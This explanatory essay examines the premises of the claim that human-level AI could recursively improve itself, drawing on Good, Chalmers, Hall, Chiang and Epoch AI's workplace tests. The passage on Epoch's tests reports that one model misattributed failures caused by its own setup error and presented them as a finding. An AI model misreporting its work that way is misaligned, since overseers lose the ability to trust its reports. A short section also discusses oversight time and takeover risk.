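# Could a human-level AI improve itself until it reaches a limit? The claim and its hidden assumptions

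## The claim and the steps it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. The best-known claim about it is that once an AI system is as good as a person, it can build a better version of itself, which can build a better one still, and so on until the process hits some limit. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) reported a version in which the upgrade cycle becomes a closed loop once AI systems can run it better than people can. People are then no longer useful to it, and computing power is the only limit left. The claim depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

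### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic statement of the claim in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

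Good's machine starts out far better than every human at everything, whereas the everyday claim starts from a machine only as good as people. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), imagines engineers starting with a machine whose inborn intelligence is about that of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could then build one that matched a human baby, and with slightly more, a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, meaning faster than any science ever had. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. The essay is more cautious than his famous 1965 paragraph. In it, Good allowed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought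 a ceiling unlikely.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that if people can create a machine equivalent to a human, there is little doubt that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards, and that those would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also described how this might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware would stop improving, and people would have very powerful machines that they could not improve further.

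*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may well have coined it. In his version, a program works on its own code. He called it a "seed AI", an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added a "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book's fourth chapter, explains as the point when much of the improvement comes from the AI itself. He thought a fast or medium-paced rise from there was more likely than a slow one. Bostrom wrote that the process "might continue long enough" to end in an explosion, a weaker claim than Good's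 "unquestionably".

### How an AI model is made

Good's phrase "design even better machines" had little concrete meaning when he wrote it, because nobody had built a thinking machine of any kind. That design work is now fairly concrete. A modern AI model is a program containing an enormous number of adjustable numbers. Developers choose a structure for the program, gather a huge amount of text, code and images, and train the program on this data, which sets the numbers automatically. The program predicts a missing piece of the data, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats an immense number of times. A further round of training rewards good answers and completed tasks.

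A model needs data, compute (the computing power used for training), and a recipe, which covers the structure of the program, the training procedure, and the choice of data. Researchers improve the recipe mostly by training one small model with a change and another without it, then comparing them. These experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent only a tenth of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models.

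Better recipes raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

"Making a better version" usually means that a company trains a new model with a better recipe, better data or more compute. An AI system can help by proposing changes, writing code, running experiments, reading the results, or producing and filtering training data. Whether buying more chips should count as self-improvement is debatable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it should not, because a system with more memory of the same type performs better but is no better at improving itself (*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*,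 2015). To count as self-improving, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

### Seven premises

With the work described this way, the everyday claim comes apart into seven premises.

1. An AI system performs at human level, meaning that it matches people on a stated set of tasks. Which people, which tasks and at what cost all make a difference.
2. It can therefore do the work of AI research. Good got this step free, because his definition covered every intellectual activity, machine design included. A system that matches people at many tasks might still fail at this one.
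3. That work is enough to produce a better system. Research runs on compute and data as well as ideas, and a brilliant proposal is worth little to a laboratory with no chips to test it on.
4. The better system is better at the same work. Yampolskiy notes that general-purpose software can improve in one area while getting worse in another, so a successor might beat its predecessor at medicine or law and be no better at AI research.
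5. Gains do not shrink faster than ability grows. Each successor is a stronger researcher, but it may also face harder problems, its predecessors having solved the easy ones.
6. People, or the AI system itself, can recognise improvements, keep them and want them.
7. Nothing stops the process before it reaches a limit far above human level.

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers combined the fourth and fifth premises into what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, the rest of the argument follows by induction. The first system designs a slightly more intelligent one, which does the same in turn, and after enough generations the latest system is far more intelligent than the first.

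Even if every system builds a better successor, the total improvement depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose ability has a scale on which "10 per cent better" means something, which is already a large assumption. If every system designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, fifty generations multiply ability by about 117. If the percentage gain instead halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began, however many generations follow.

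Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about Good, whose "unquestionably" was too strong on their account. Full automation of AI research would satisfy the first three premises, but it would not guarantee an explosion. Ideas may become harder to find, or progress may hit a bottleneck, an input that limits it however plentiful the others are.

The argument's seven premises are not independent, so it may be stronger than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be slightly under even. But a system able enough to satisfy the early premises might also find ways around an obstacle to the later ones. Yudkowsky (2013) relies on this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* when he compares self-improving AI with a nuclear pile. Uranium bricks do nothing about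 a rod that absorbs their neutrons, while a capable agent short of some resource looks for a substitute or a way to get more. How well this answers an objection depends on the obstacle. An ingenious system could need fewer experiments, for instance, but it may still need some.

### Three conclusions

People draw three different conclusions from the argument, and the slide from one to another is easy to miss.

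| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI to some extent | Parts of 2 and 3 (AI does some useful research), and 6 (improvements get recognised and kept) | Human-level performance; gains that last |
| The improvement accelerates | The same, plus 4 (successors are better at the work) and a strict form of 5 (gains outrun the growing difficulty) | Full automation; a distant limit |
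| The improvement continues to a limit far above human level | 1 to 4 and 6 at every stage, a weak form of 5, and 7 (nothing stops it early) | Acceleration |

The modest conclusion is so weak that ordinary software satisfies it, with no need for a human-level machine. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. If a programmer applies it to its own source code, it might become 20 per cent more efficient. A second pass might add 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the self-improvement stops because there is nothing left to gain.

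For progress to accelerate, the successor has to be better at AI research by enough to outpace the research's growing difficulty. The wording of the fifth premise covers a borderline case in which ability and difficulty grow exactly in step. Progress then continues at a constant percentage rate. This exponential growth would be impressive, but its rate would not increase. People can still contribute to self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as acceleration that continues with human labour and other outside inputs held fixed, rather than set to zero. Acceleration can also be temporary. They describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part becomes the obstacle.

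The third conclusion is the most demanding, since the same steps have to succeed repeatedly at levels of ability that nobody has observed. It does not require acceleration, because gains can shrink from one generation to the next and still add up to any total. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, while gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 2. The first series grows slowly, taking more than twelve thousand steps to pass 10, so a process like that might take centuries to reach a distant limit. Conversely, AI research might speed up sharply for a year and then stall a little above the human level.

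The phrase "until it reaches a limit" doesn't specify how high the limit is. Any process that stops has reached some limit, and the self-optimising program reached one after a handful of passes. The seventh premise is the only one that puts the limit far above human ability, and it needs its own argument.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The same confusion affects the term "recursive self-improvement". Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from the most advanced AI systems, write that everyone takes it to involve feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some people apply the term to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to full autonomy.

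The programmer Simon Willison describes recursive self-improvement loosely, in the description of a topic tag on his blog, as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison 2026). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic define it more strictly. In a June 2026 essay that Cunningham quotes, they reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and add that "we are not there yet". Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of that kind from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes AI laboratories more productive and the gains compound. The researcher Richard Socher, whose company's stated aim is recursive self-improvement, told TechCrunch that it means automating the whole process of thinking up, implementing and validating research ideas.

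Yampolskiy's definition is stricter in another way. It requires a recursively self-improving system to get better at improving itself, and in theory such a system avoids diminishing returns. The definition therefore includes the fifth premise. Under this definition, the fact that AI systems help with AI research is not enough to show that recursive self-improvement is under way, because whether the returns diminish is still unknown.

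Cunningham and colleagues dropped the term "recursive self-improvement" from their technical work because of this confusion. They separate feedback loops, which most technologies have, from "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Even then, they note, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate condition, as is an intelligence explosion, which they define mathematically as capability going to infinity in a finite time. That is a much stronger condition than Good's picture of machines leaving people far behind. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to make better ones, which help in turn. This definition has the advantage of leaving automation and acceleration open, which makes the claim that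 recursive self-improvement has begun much less dramatic than it sounds.

### Why the speed matters

The pace of improvement matters for catastrophic risk mainly because developers need time to test a new model, correct its faults and decide what to let it do, and governments need time to respond to what it makes possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than that capacity, but they caution that this does not prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare. Yudkowsky illustrates how much pace can matter with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others,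 the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. They had that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Had the pile reached the same multiplication without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The comparable delay in AI development is the generation time, the time from one system to the next improved one that takes over the work. A cycle of several months leaves people chances to test and intervene that a cycle of several days would not.

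## What "human level" means and what follows from it

The everyday claim's first premise is that an AI system reaches human level, and its second is that the system does AI research. Whether the second follows from the first depends on which humans the system matches. An average adult doesn't know how to design an AI model, and a single expert knows how to do only part of it. Companies build modern models with hundreds of researchers and engineers, who rely on other companies' chips and decades of other people's published research.

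### An adult, an expert, a team or a field

"Human level" could fairly describe a system that meets any of four standards, but the system's usefulness for AI research would depend greatly on which one it met.

| The system matches | What it could add to AI research | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Routine work under instruction, such as sorting data | Research skill |
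| One expert | One more researcher's share of the work | The skills of that expert's colleagues |
| A research team | A whole project, from the idea to the tested result | The work of all the other teams |
| The whole field | As much research as everyone now does | Any further gain, unless it is also faster or cheaper than the field |

Taken literally, "human level" means as able as one person, and one such AI system would barely speed up AI research. Suppose 10,000 equally able researchers produce a better model every year. One AI system as good as one of them adds 0.01 per cent to the workforce. Ten thousand such systems would only double the research effort.

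"As good as an AI researcher" is also vague, because the job has so many parts. The research organisation Epoch AI made a first attempt at listing the tasks involved in research at a leading AI company, and found more than sixty, in six categories. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Few human researchers do all of these tasks, so a system could equal a good researcher at that person's specialities and still be unable to do a colleague's work. Cost matters too, because a system that equalled an expert but cost a thousand times as much to run would be a major scientific achievement but too expensive to use in the expert's place.

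Good avoided most of this by starting with a machine far above every person. But he still compared the machine with individuals, and nobody designs a computer alone. A machine could outperform any single engineer and still do worse than all of them working together. Good presumably thought that "far" covered the difference. The everyday claim starts with a machine that only matches humans, so it has no such margin.

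In his paper, Chalmers labels three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Good's argument starts from at least AI+. The everyday claim starts from AI, so it also needs an argument for the step from AI to AI+.

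### Building an equal and building something better

The argument that a system as good as the people who built it can do what they did, and more, does not justify that step. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) pointed out that if people can build a machine that equals a person, then that machine can, by assumption, build another machine that equals a person. It does not follow that it can build a better one, still less an endless series of better ones.

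Hall asked what else would have to be true, and borrowed an idea from the theory of computing. A computer that can carry out a small set of basic operations is universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall wondered whether learning has a similar threshold, which he also called "universality", above which a program can improve itself without limit. We would then need to know whether the threshold exists and whether human beings are above it. If people fall slightly short, a machine could match them perfectly and get stuck where they would.

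There is some evidence that they do fall short. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they could work for a million years without building an artificial chimpanzee, and people may have a similar, slightly higher ceiling. AI researchers had spent half a century writing programs meant to improve themselves, but all of them had stalled, and some in the field had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". A more theoretical worry concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in leaning towards some kinds of pattern over others. Weakening this bias broadens what a learner can learn but eventually makes learning hopelessly slow, so perhaps every learner quick enough to be useful has a limited range.

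On the other side, Hall noted that the same reasoning would have predicted that evolution would stall at single-celled life. He put most weight on the history of science. Any one scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and tends to become set in their ways. But the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, sometimes with ones that run against human instinct, such as the idea that the ground is moving. Its members have different biases, and sooner or later someone's bias fits the problem. Hall concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. This seems too quick, because a few centuries of progress show only that science has not yet hit a ceiling, and the ceiling could still be a long way off.

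Hall suggested that the average person may be just below the threshold for open-ended self-improvement. He reckoned that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done" while one at 140 or 200 would take off. The numbers are crude, and Hall himself pointed out that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate, but the distinction between average people and research scientists holds without them. On his analysis, human-level systems would have to match research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them, before self-improvement could continue without limit. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others had supposed.

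Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. This was a reasonable guess in 2007, when automatic programming was one of the least advanced parts of the field, but it was wrong. Coding is now among the things AI models do best, so a generally competent AI needs less further progress to be useful in AI research than he thought, at least for the part that involves writing software.

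### Chiang's objection

Hall thought the threshold was within reach. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang sees no good reason to believe in a runaway process at all (*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, 2021). He compares Good's argument with St Anselm's medieval proof of God's existence. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine, reasoned that a God who did not exist would be less great than one who did, and concluded that God exists. Chiang objects that Good's conclusion, like Anselm's, rests mostly on a definition, in Good's case that of an ultraintelligent machine.

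He imagines the process happening to people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to turn a person with an IQ of 300 into one with 350, who would solve the harder problem of getting to 400, and so on. If intelligence worked like this, we should already see it at lower IQs, where the problem should be easier. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, or make an animal cleverer. Perhaps nobody is intelligent enough yet. Even then, a person with an IQ of 300 might only be able to raise everyone else to 200, which would be a remarkable achievement, but the process would end there.

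This part of the objection is weaker than it looks. Raising someone's IQ means altering a living brain, which did not evolve to be altered. AI developers rarely face that problem, because they can train a new model instead. Chiang adds that scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and still do not fully understand its behaviour, so the prospects for understanding an 86-billion-neuron brain are poor. But developers have produced a long series of better models without understanding in any detail how they work. Chiang anticipated this reply. He said it implies hidden "intelligence knobs", and in 2021 he was not sure there were many good candidates for such knobs.

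The candidate he took most seriously was speed. An AI program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person, would get a century of working time in a year. At a thousand lines of code a day, which is very productive, it could almost write Windows XP, reportedly 45 million lines long. It still might not write an AI better than itself, because that takes a research breakthrough, and an average programmer may never have one however long they work. Chiang and Hall agree on this, and they seem to be right, because speed multiplies whatever ability is already there.

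Chiang's most instructive example is the compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can execute. A programmer has a poor one, CompilerZero, which runs slowly and produces slow programs. She thinks of better ways to translate, writes the source code for a new compiler, and uses CompilerZero to translate it. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because CompilerZero produced it. She then uses CompilerOne to translate its own source code and gets CompilerTwo, which produces fast programs and also runs fast, so a program has now improved itself. But when she uses CompilerTwo to translate the same source code, she gets another copy of CompilerTwo, and she will get the same result each time she repeats this.

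The process stops because the quality of a compiler's output depends on its source code, while its speed depends on the compiler that translated it. Compiling itself can make the program faster once, but repeating the process brings no further gain because the source code, which contains all the programmer's ideas, has not changed. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program stopped improving for a similar reason, though only after several passes.

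So a program that can work on itself will not necessarily keep improving. The example has less force against a system that can write new source code, because the real advance in the story came when the programmer thought of a better way to translate, and an AI system that matched her could do that too. Chiang would answer that human programmers have made all the progress in compilers since the 1960s, and that anyone who expects machines to take over from them should give a reason. That is fair, so the second premise still needs support.

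Chiang also worries about generality, because a program is easier to make efficient when its job is narrowly defined. Halide, a programming language for image processing, has a compiler that can match or beat human experts at that one job, but the compiler cannot compile itself because the language lacks the features needed to write one. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they are less efficient. Chiang asked how far anyone could optimise a system for every possible situation at once, and his examples of AI were programs that played chess or *Jeopardy!*. Developers have since built single models that improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. This weakens the worry, but nobody has shown that general improvement can go on indefinitely.

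Chiang's point is about what counts as a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion. He does not say that one is impossible, and he doubts that anyone could prove that it is.

### Methods that extend past the human level

Chalmers offers a reason for at least the first step. He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process enough to have a child far more intelligent than any human. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, since even a perfect copy would only be as intelligent as the original. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible. If one of them reaches human level, a larger model, a longer run or a better procedure will probably produce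 something more intelligent.

His argument has three premises: human-level AI will come from an extendible method, people will soon afterwards be able to extend that method, and the extended method will produce a system above the human level. If all three are true, AI leads to AI+ unless something intervenes. The human-level system does not need to do any AI research, because the people who built it can extend the method themselves. Hall's observation that building an equal does not imply building a superior therefore does not undermine the argument, since an extendible method would be unlikely to stop at an equal.

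It also supplies what Chiang asked for, since model size, training data, compute and the training recipe are all "knobs" that developers have kept turning with good results. They were still doing so in late 2026, when models already matched or beat experts in some fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into an index. The top score on that index was 169 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

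Physical differences between brains and computers also suggest that AI could go well beyond human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, argues that human level reflects accidents of biology. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. Human brain size is limited because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a building. The gap between Einstein and the village idiot looks huge to people, but it is small beside the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. If so, AI progress that has gone from mouse to village idiot would be unlikely to stop within the narrow human range.

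One reason for doubt is that models learn largely by imitating what people have written, so they might stall near the level of those people. The human band would then be a natural stopping place after all. The later stage of training, which rewards correct answers and completed tasks, does not have this limit, though it works best where someone can check the answer. Chalmers's argument also sets no limit on the resources an extension requires, so one that takes ten times as much as the last still counts. The argument makes AI+ likely once there is human-level AI, but leaves open whether the steps after that come quickly, slowly or at all.

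### Copies and speed

Software that matches one human expert matters far more than another human expert would, because people can copy it and run it faster without making it any more capable.

The ability to copy AIs answers one of Chiang's objections. Chiang argues that innovation comes from many people building on one another's work. James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked for decades afterwards, but other people made the later breakthroughs in DNA research, so he thinks two sped-up AI versions of them would be a poor substitute for the world's molecular biologists. Because only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, he suggests that developers might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one at that level, and perhaps eight billion to match all of humanity. This would be true if AIs varied at random,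 as people do. But once developers have one system that can do a physicist's work, they can make as many copies as they have chips to run.

A rough calculation shows how many that might be. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not describe any particular model. AI models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. Training takes about 6 arithmetical operations for each parameter (each of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token: 2 to make a prediction, and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Running the finished model takes only the first 2. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data:

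- compute for training = 6 × *N* × *D*
- compute for producing one token = 2 × *N*
- tokens that the training compute could produce = 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

The size of the model cancels out. If developers train it on 30 trillion tokens, the same amount of compute could produce 90 trillion.

Suppose a researcher's thinking and writing amount to 10 tokens a second, for 8 hours a day over 100 working days. That is 28.8 million tokens. Dividing 90 trillion by 28.8 million gives about 3.1 million researchers. If the training run took 100 days, the company could switch the same chips to running the model when training finished, and get the work of 3.1 million people over the next 100 days. Because the model can run 24 hours a day instead of 8, this would take only about a million copies, or about 100,000 copies running at ten times the speed.

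Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also estimated large numbers, but from chip supply. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to calculate how many chips the industry could make. They found that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. This estimate covers the world's supply of compute rather than one company's training run, and delays in building data centres could delay the use of some of it.

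The figure of 3 million depends on several assumptions, some of them generous. It assumes that running a model uses chips as efficiently as training does. Training keeps chips busy because they process huge amounts of text at once. A running model produces tokens one after another, and the chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to read long documents. The rate of 10 tokens a second is a guess too, and a system that makes many false starts would need more tokens than a person to get the same result. If these three problems each cut the total by a factor of ten, the 3.1 million would fall to 3,100, which is still the size of a large research laboratory.

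Another assumption is that the work divides neatly among the copies. Much of it may not, particularly where all the copies are waiting for the same experiment to finish. The copies may also lack the variety of biases that Hall credited for science's success. They all have the same training and presumably many of the same blind spots, so they could all make the same mistake. Developers can give the copies different instructions or combine models from different companies, but it is unclear how much of a real community's variety this would restore.

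The most important assumption is that each copy does work as good as a researcher's. If that is wrong, the calculation gives an amount of lower-quality work the chips could produce rather than a number of researchers. Errors in the other inputs change only the number of researchers.

### How uneven parity is

Epoch AI has tested that assumption on its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his job in February 2026, and AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch then built a larger test. Mantell and Stewart explain that in the October round, six AI models attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no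 human help.

The graders used a list of what Epoch would expect from a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. This does not mean that they were 65 per cent of the way to replacing anyone, because the points they earned may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

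The November round covered newer models, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. A single measure of "level" therefore missed a large difference in how well the two models did the job. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether they had reached human level at that task depended on whether Epoch would otherwise have paid a contractor or an employee to do it.

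The failures were concentrated in the skills that a self-improving system would need most. Models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. Hong and colleagues report that in October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup mistake had caused them. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which counts against the idea that copies of a model could make up for one another's weaknesses by checking each other's work.

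Epoch's test probably understates what AI can do for the organisation because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make the models look inadequate. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample, and none of them involves training a frontier model.

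Other measurements are just as uneven. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. The same model misread its own botched experiment. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it set a record on benchmarks in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on those in software engineering. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system had managed 2.5 per cent when the index was launched.

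The rise is steep, but even a much higher score would not show that AI could do a whole job from start to finish. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at three benchmarks of this kind, including the Remote Labor Index, and found their tasks too well defined and self-contained to support that conclusion. A freelancer's client has already decided what needs doing, whereas deciding what to try next is a large part of AI research. Owen (2026) used a new test called InnovationEval to address the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and the early answer was no.

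## How education, medicine and sanitation made people more capable

People are at human level by definition. If human-level ability were enough for a system to redesign itself, we might expect people to have redesigned their own minds by now. They haven't, but they have become more capable. Over the past century or so, people in rich countries have come to live longer, stay in school longer and score higher on intelligence tests. This is the best-documented case of a human-level system improving, and it happened quite differently from the process in the everyday claim.

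"More capable" can mean three things. Removing a deficit lets people reach a level their brains could already have reached, as iodine does where diets lack it. Raising potential would let even a healthy, well-fed and well-taught person do more than any such person before. Adding knowledge and tools, such as algebra and calculators, lets the same brain solve new problems. The everyday claim is mostly about raising potential, because each AI system in the chain has to think better than the last as well as know more. A rise in test scores or earnings could come from any of the three, so we need the details of each study to judge which one caused it.

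### Schooling

Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so graduates' higher scores don't show that school made them cleverer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 28 studies that each used one of three methods to avoid this problem. The studies drew on 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. Each estimate was converted into IQ points per extra year of education, on the usual scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The average gain was 3.4 points a year, but it varied a lot with the method.

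| Method | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test people when young and again years later, and adjust for the first score | 1.2 points | The first test measures ability imperfectly, so the adjustment is only partial |
| Compare people who did and did not have to stay in school longer because of a new law | 2.1 points | The law mostly affects pupils who would have left as early as they could |
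| Compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points | No study in the set checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

A Norwegian reform illustrates the method based on new laws. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some areas earlier than in others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes the timing as essentially random, so young men from areas that had made the change were comparable with those from areas that had not. The men took an intelligence test at 19, when they entered military service. In a sample of over 100,000, each extra year of school added about 3.7 points.

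The gains last fairly well. In the studies that tested people twice, the benefit of an extra year shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83, while the studies of new laws showed no significant decline with age. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob contrast this with preschool programmes, whose effects tend to fade by early adulthood. They suggest that extra schooling may lead people into more complex jobs, which help maintain the gains. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results lowered the three estimates only modestly, to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points.

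The lowest of the three estimates is the most doubtful. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* treats it as an estimate for higher education, and questions whether higher education affects intelligence at all, because the first test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, but one was having a bad day and is more able than the score suggests. That person is more likely to go to university and more likely to do well on a later test. Adjusting for the first score doesn't remove this existing difference, so the estimate wrongly includes it as an effect of university.

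The figures of 5.2, 2.1 and 1.2 run roughly from the start of school to university, so the decline could reflect diminishing returns or differences in method. Multiplying 3.4 points by twelve years of school also doesn't show that school adds 41 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit of each extra year to shrink eventually, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

Schools mostly add knowledge and skills. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes teaching these as the main purpose of schooling, and suggests two ways schooling might also improve reasoning. Knowledge can give people better strategies for solving problems and taking tests, and years of mental stimulation might change the brain itself. The studies based on school starting dates found a gain of 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on other tests, so pupils seem to gain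 more than the facts their teachers taught them. It is unclear whether they gain general intelligence, because nearly all the studies looked at scores on particular tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no study that had tested whether the extra IQ points themselves make people healthier or better at their jobs.

### Iodine

Adding iodine to salt is a much clearer case of removing a deficit. The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a baby's brain needs to develop normally before birth. In places where the soil and water contain little iodine, people used to get too little from food. The Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt across the United States in 1924, and the shortage largely disappeared within a few years.

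The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used the sudden introduction of iodised salt in 1924 to estimate how much a shortage of iodine had held people back. They identified the iodine-poor parts of the country from medical records of the First World War draft. Then they used military records from the Second World War to compare men born before and after 1924, in iodine-poor areas and elsewhere. A nationwide improvement in schools would have helped men from both kinds of area, so an extra gain in the iodine-poor areas suggested that the salt was responsible. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the worst shortage, or a little under 4 points when averaged over everyone.

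The 15-point figure is an indirect estimate, because the economists did not have the men's test scores. They worked from how many recruits went into the air force, which took men with higher scores. But Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues also found benefits using a different kind of data. In *When It Rains It Pours*, they compared people whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy with slightly older people, again across places with more and less deficiency. Iodine raised incomes by 11 per cent, mostly by changing the working lives of young women.

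Iodised salt was cheap and worked within one generation, and people could use it without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. The gain could not be repeated, because a child who already gets enough iodine doesn't benefit from more. Too much can also do harm. Deaths from thyroid disease rose sharply just after 1924, mainly among older people.

### Clean water

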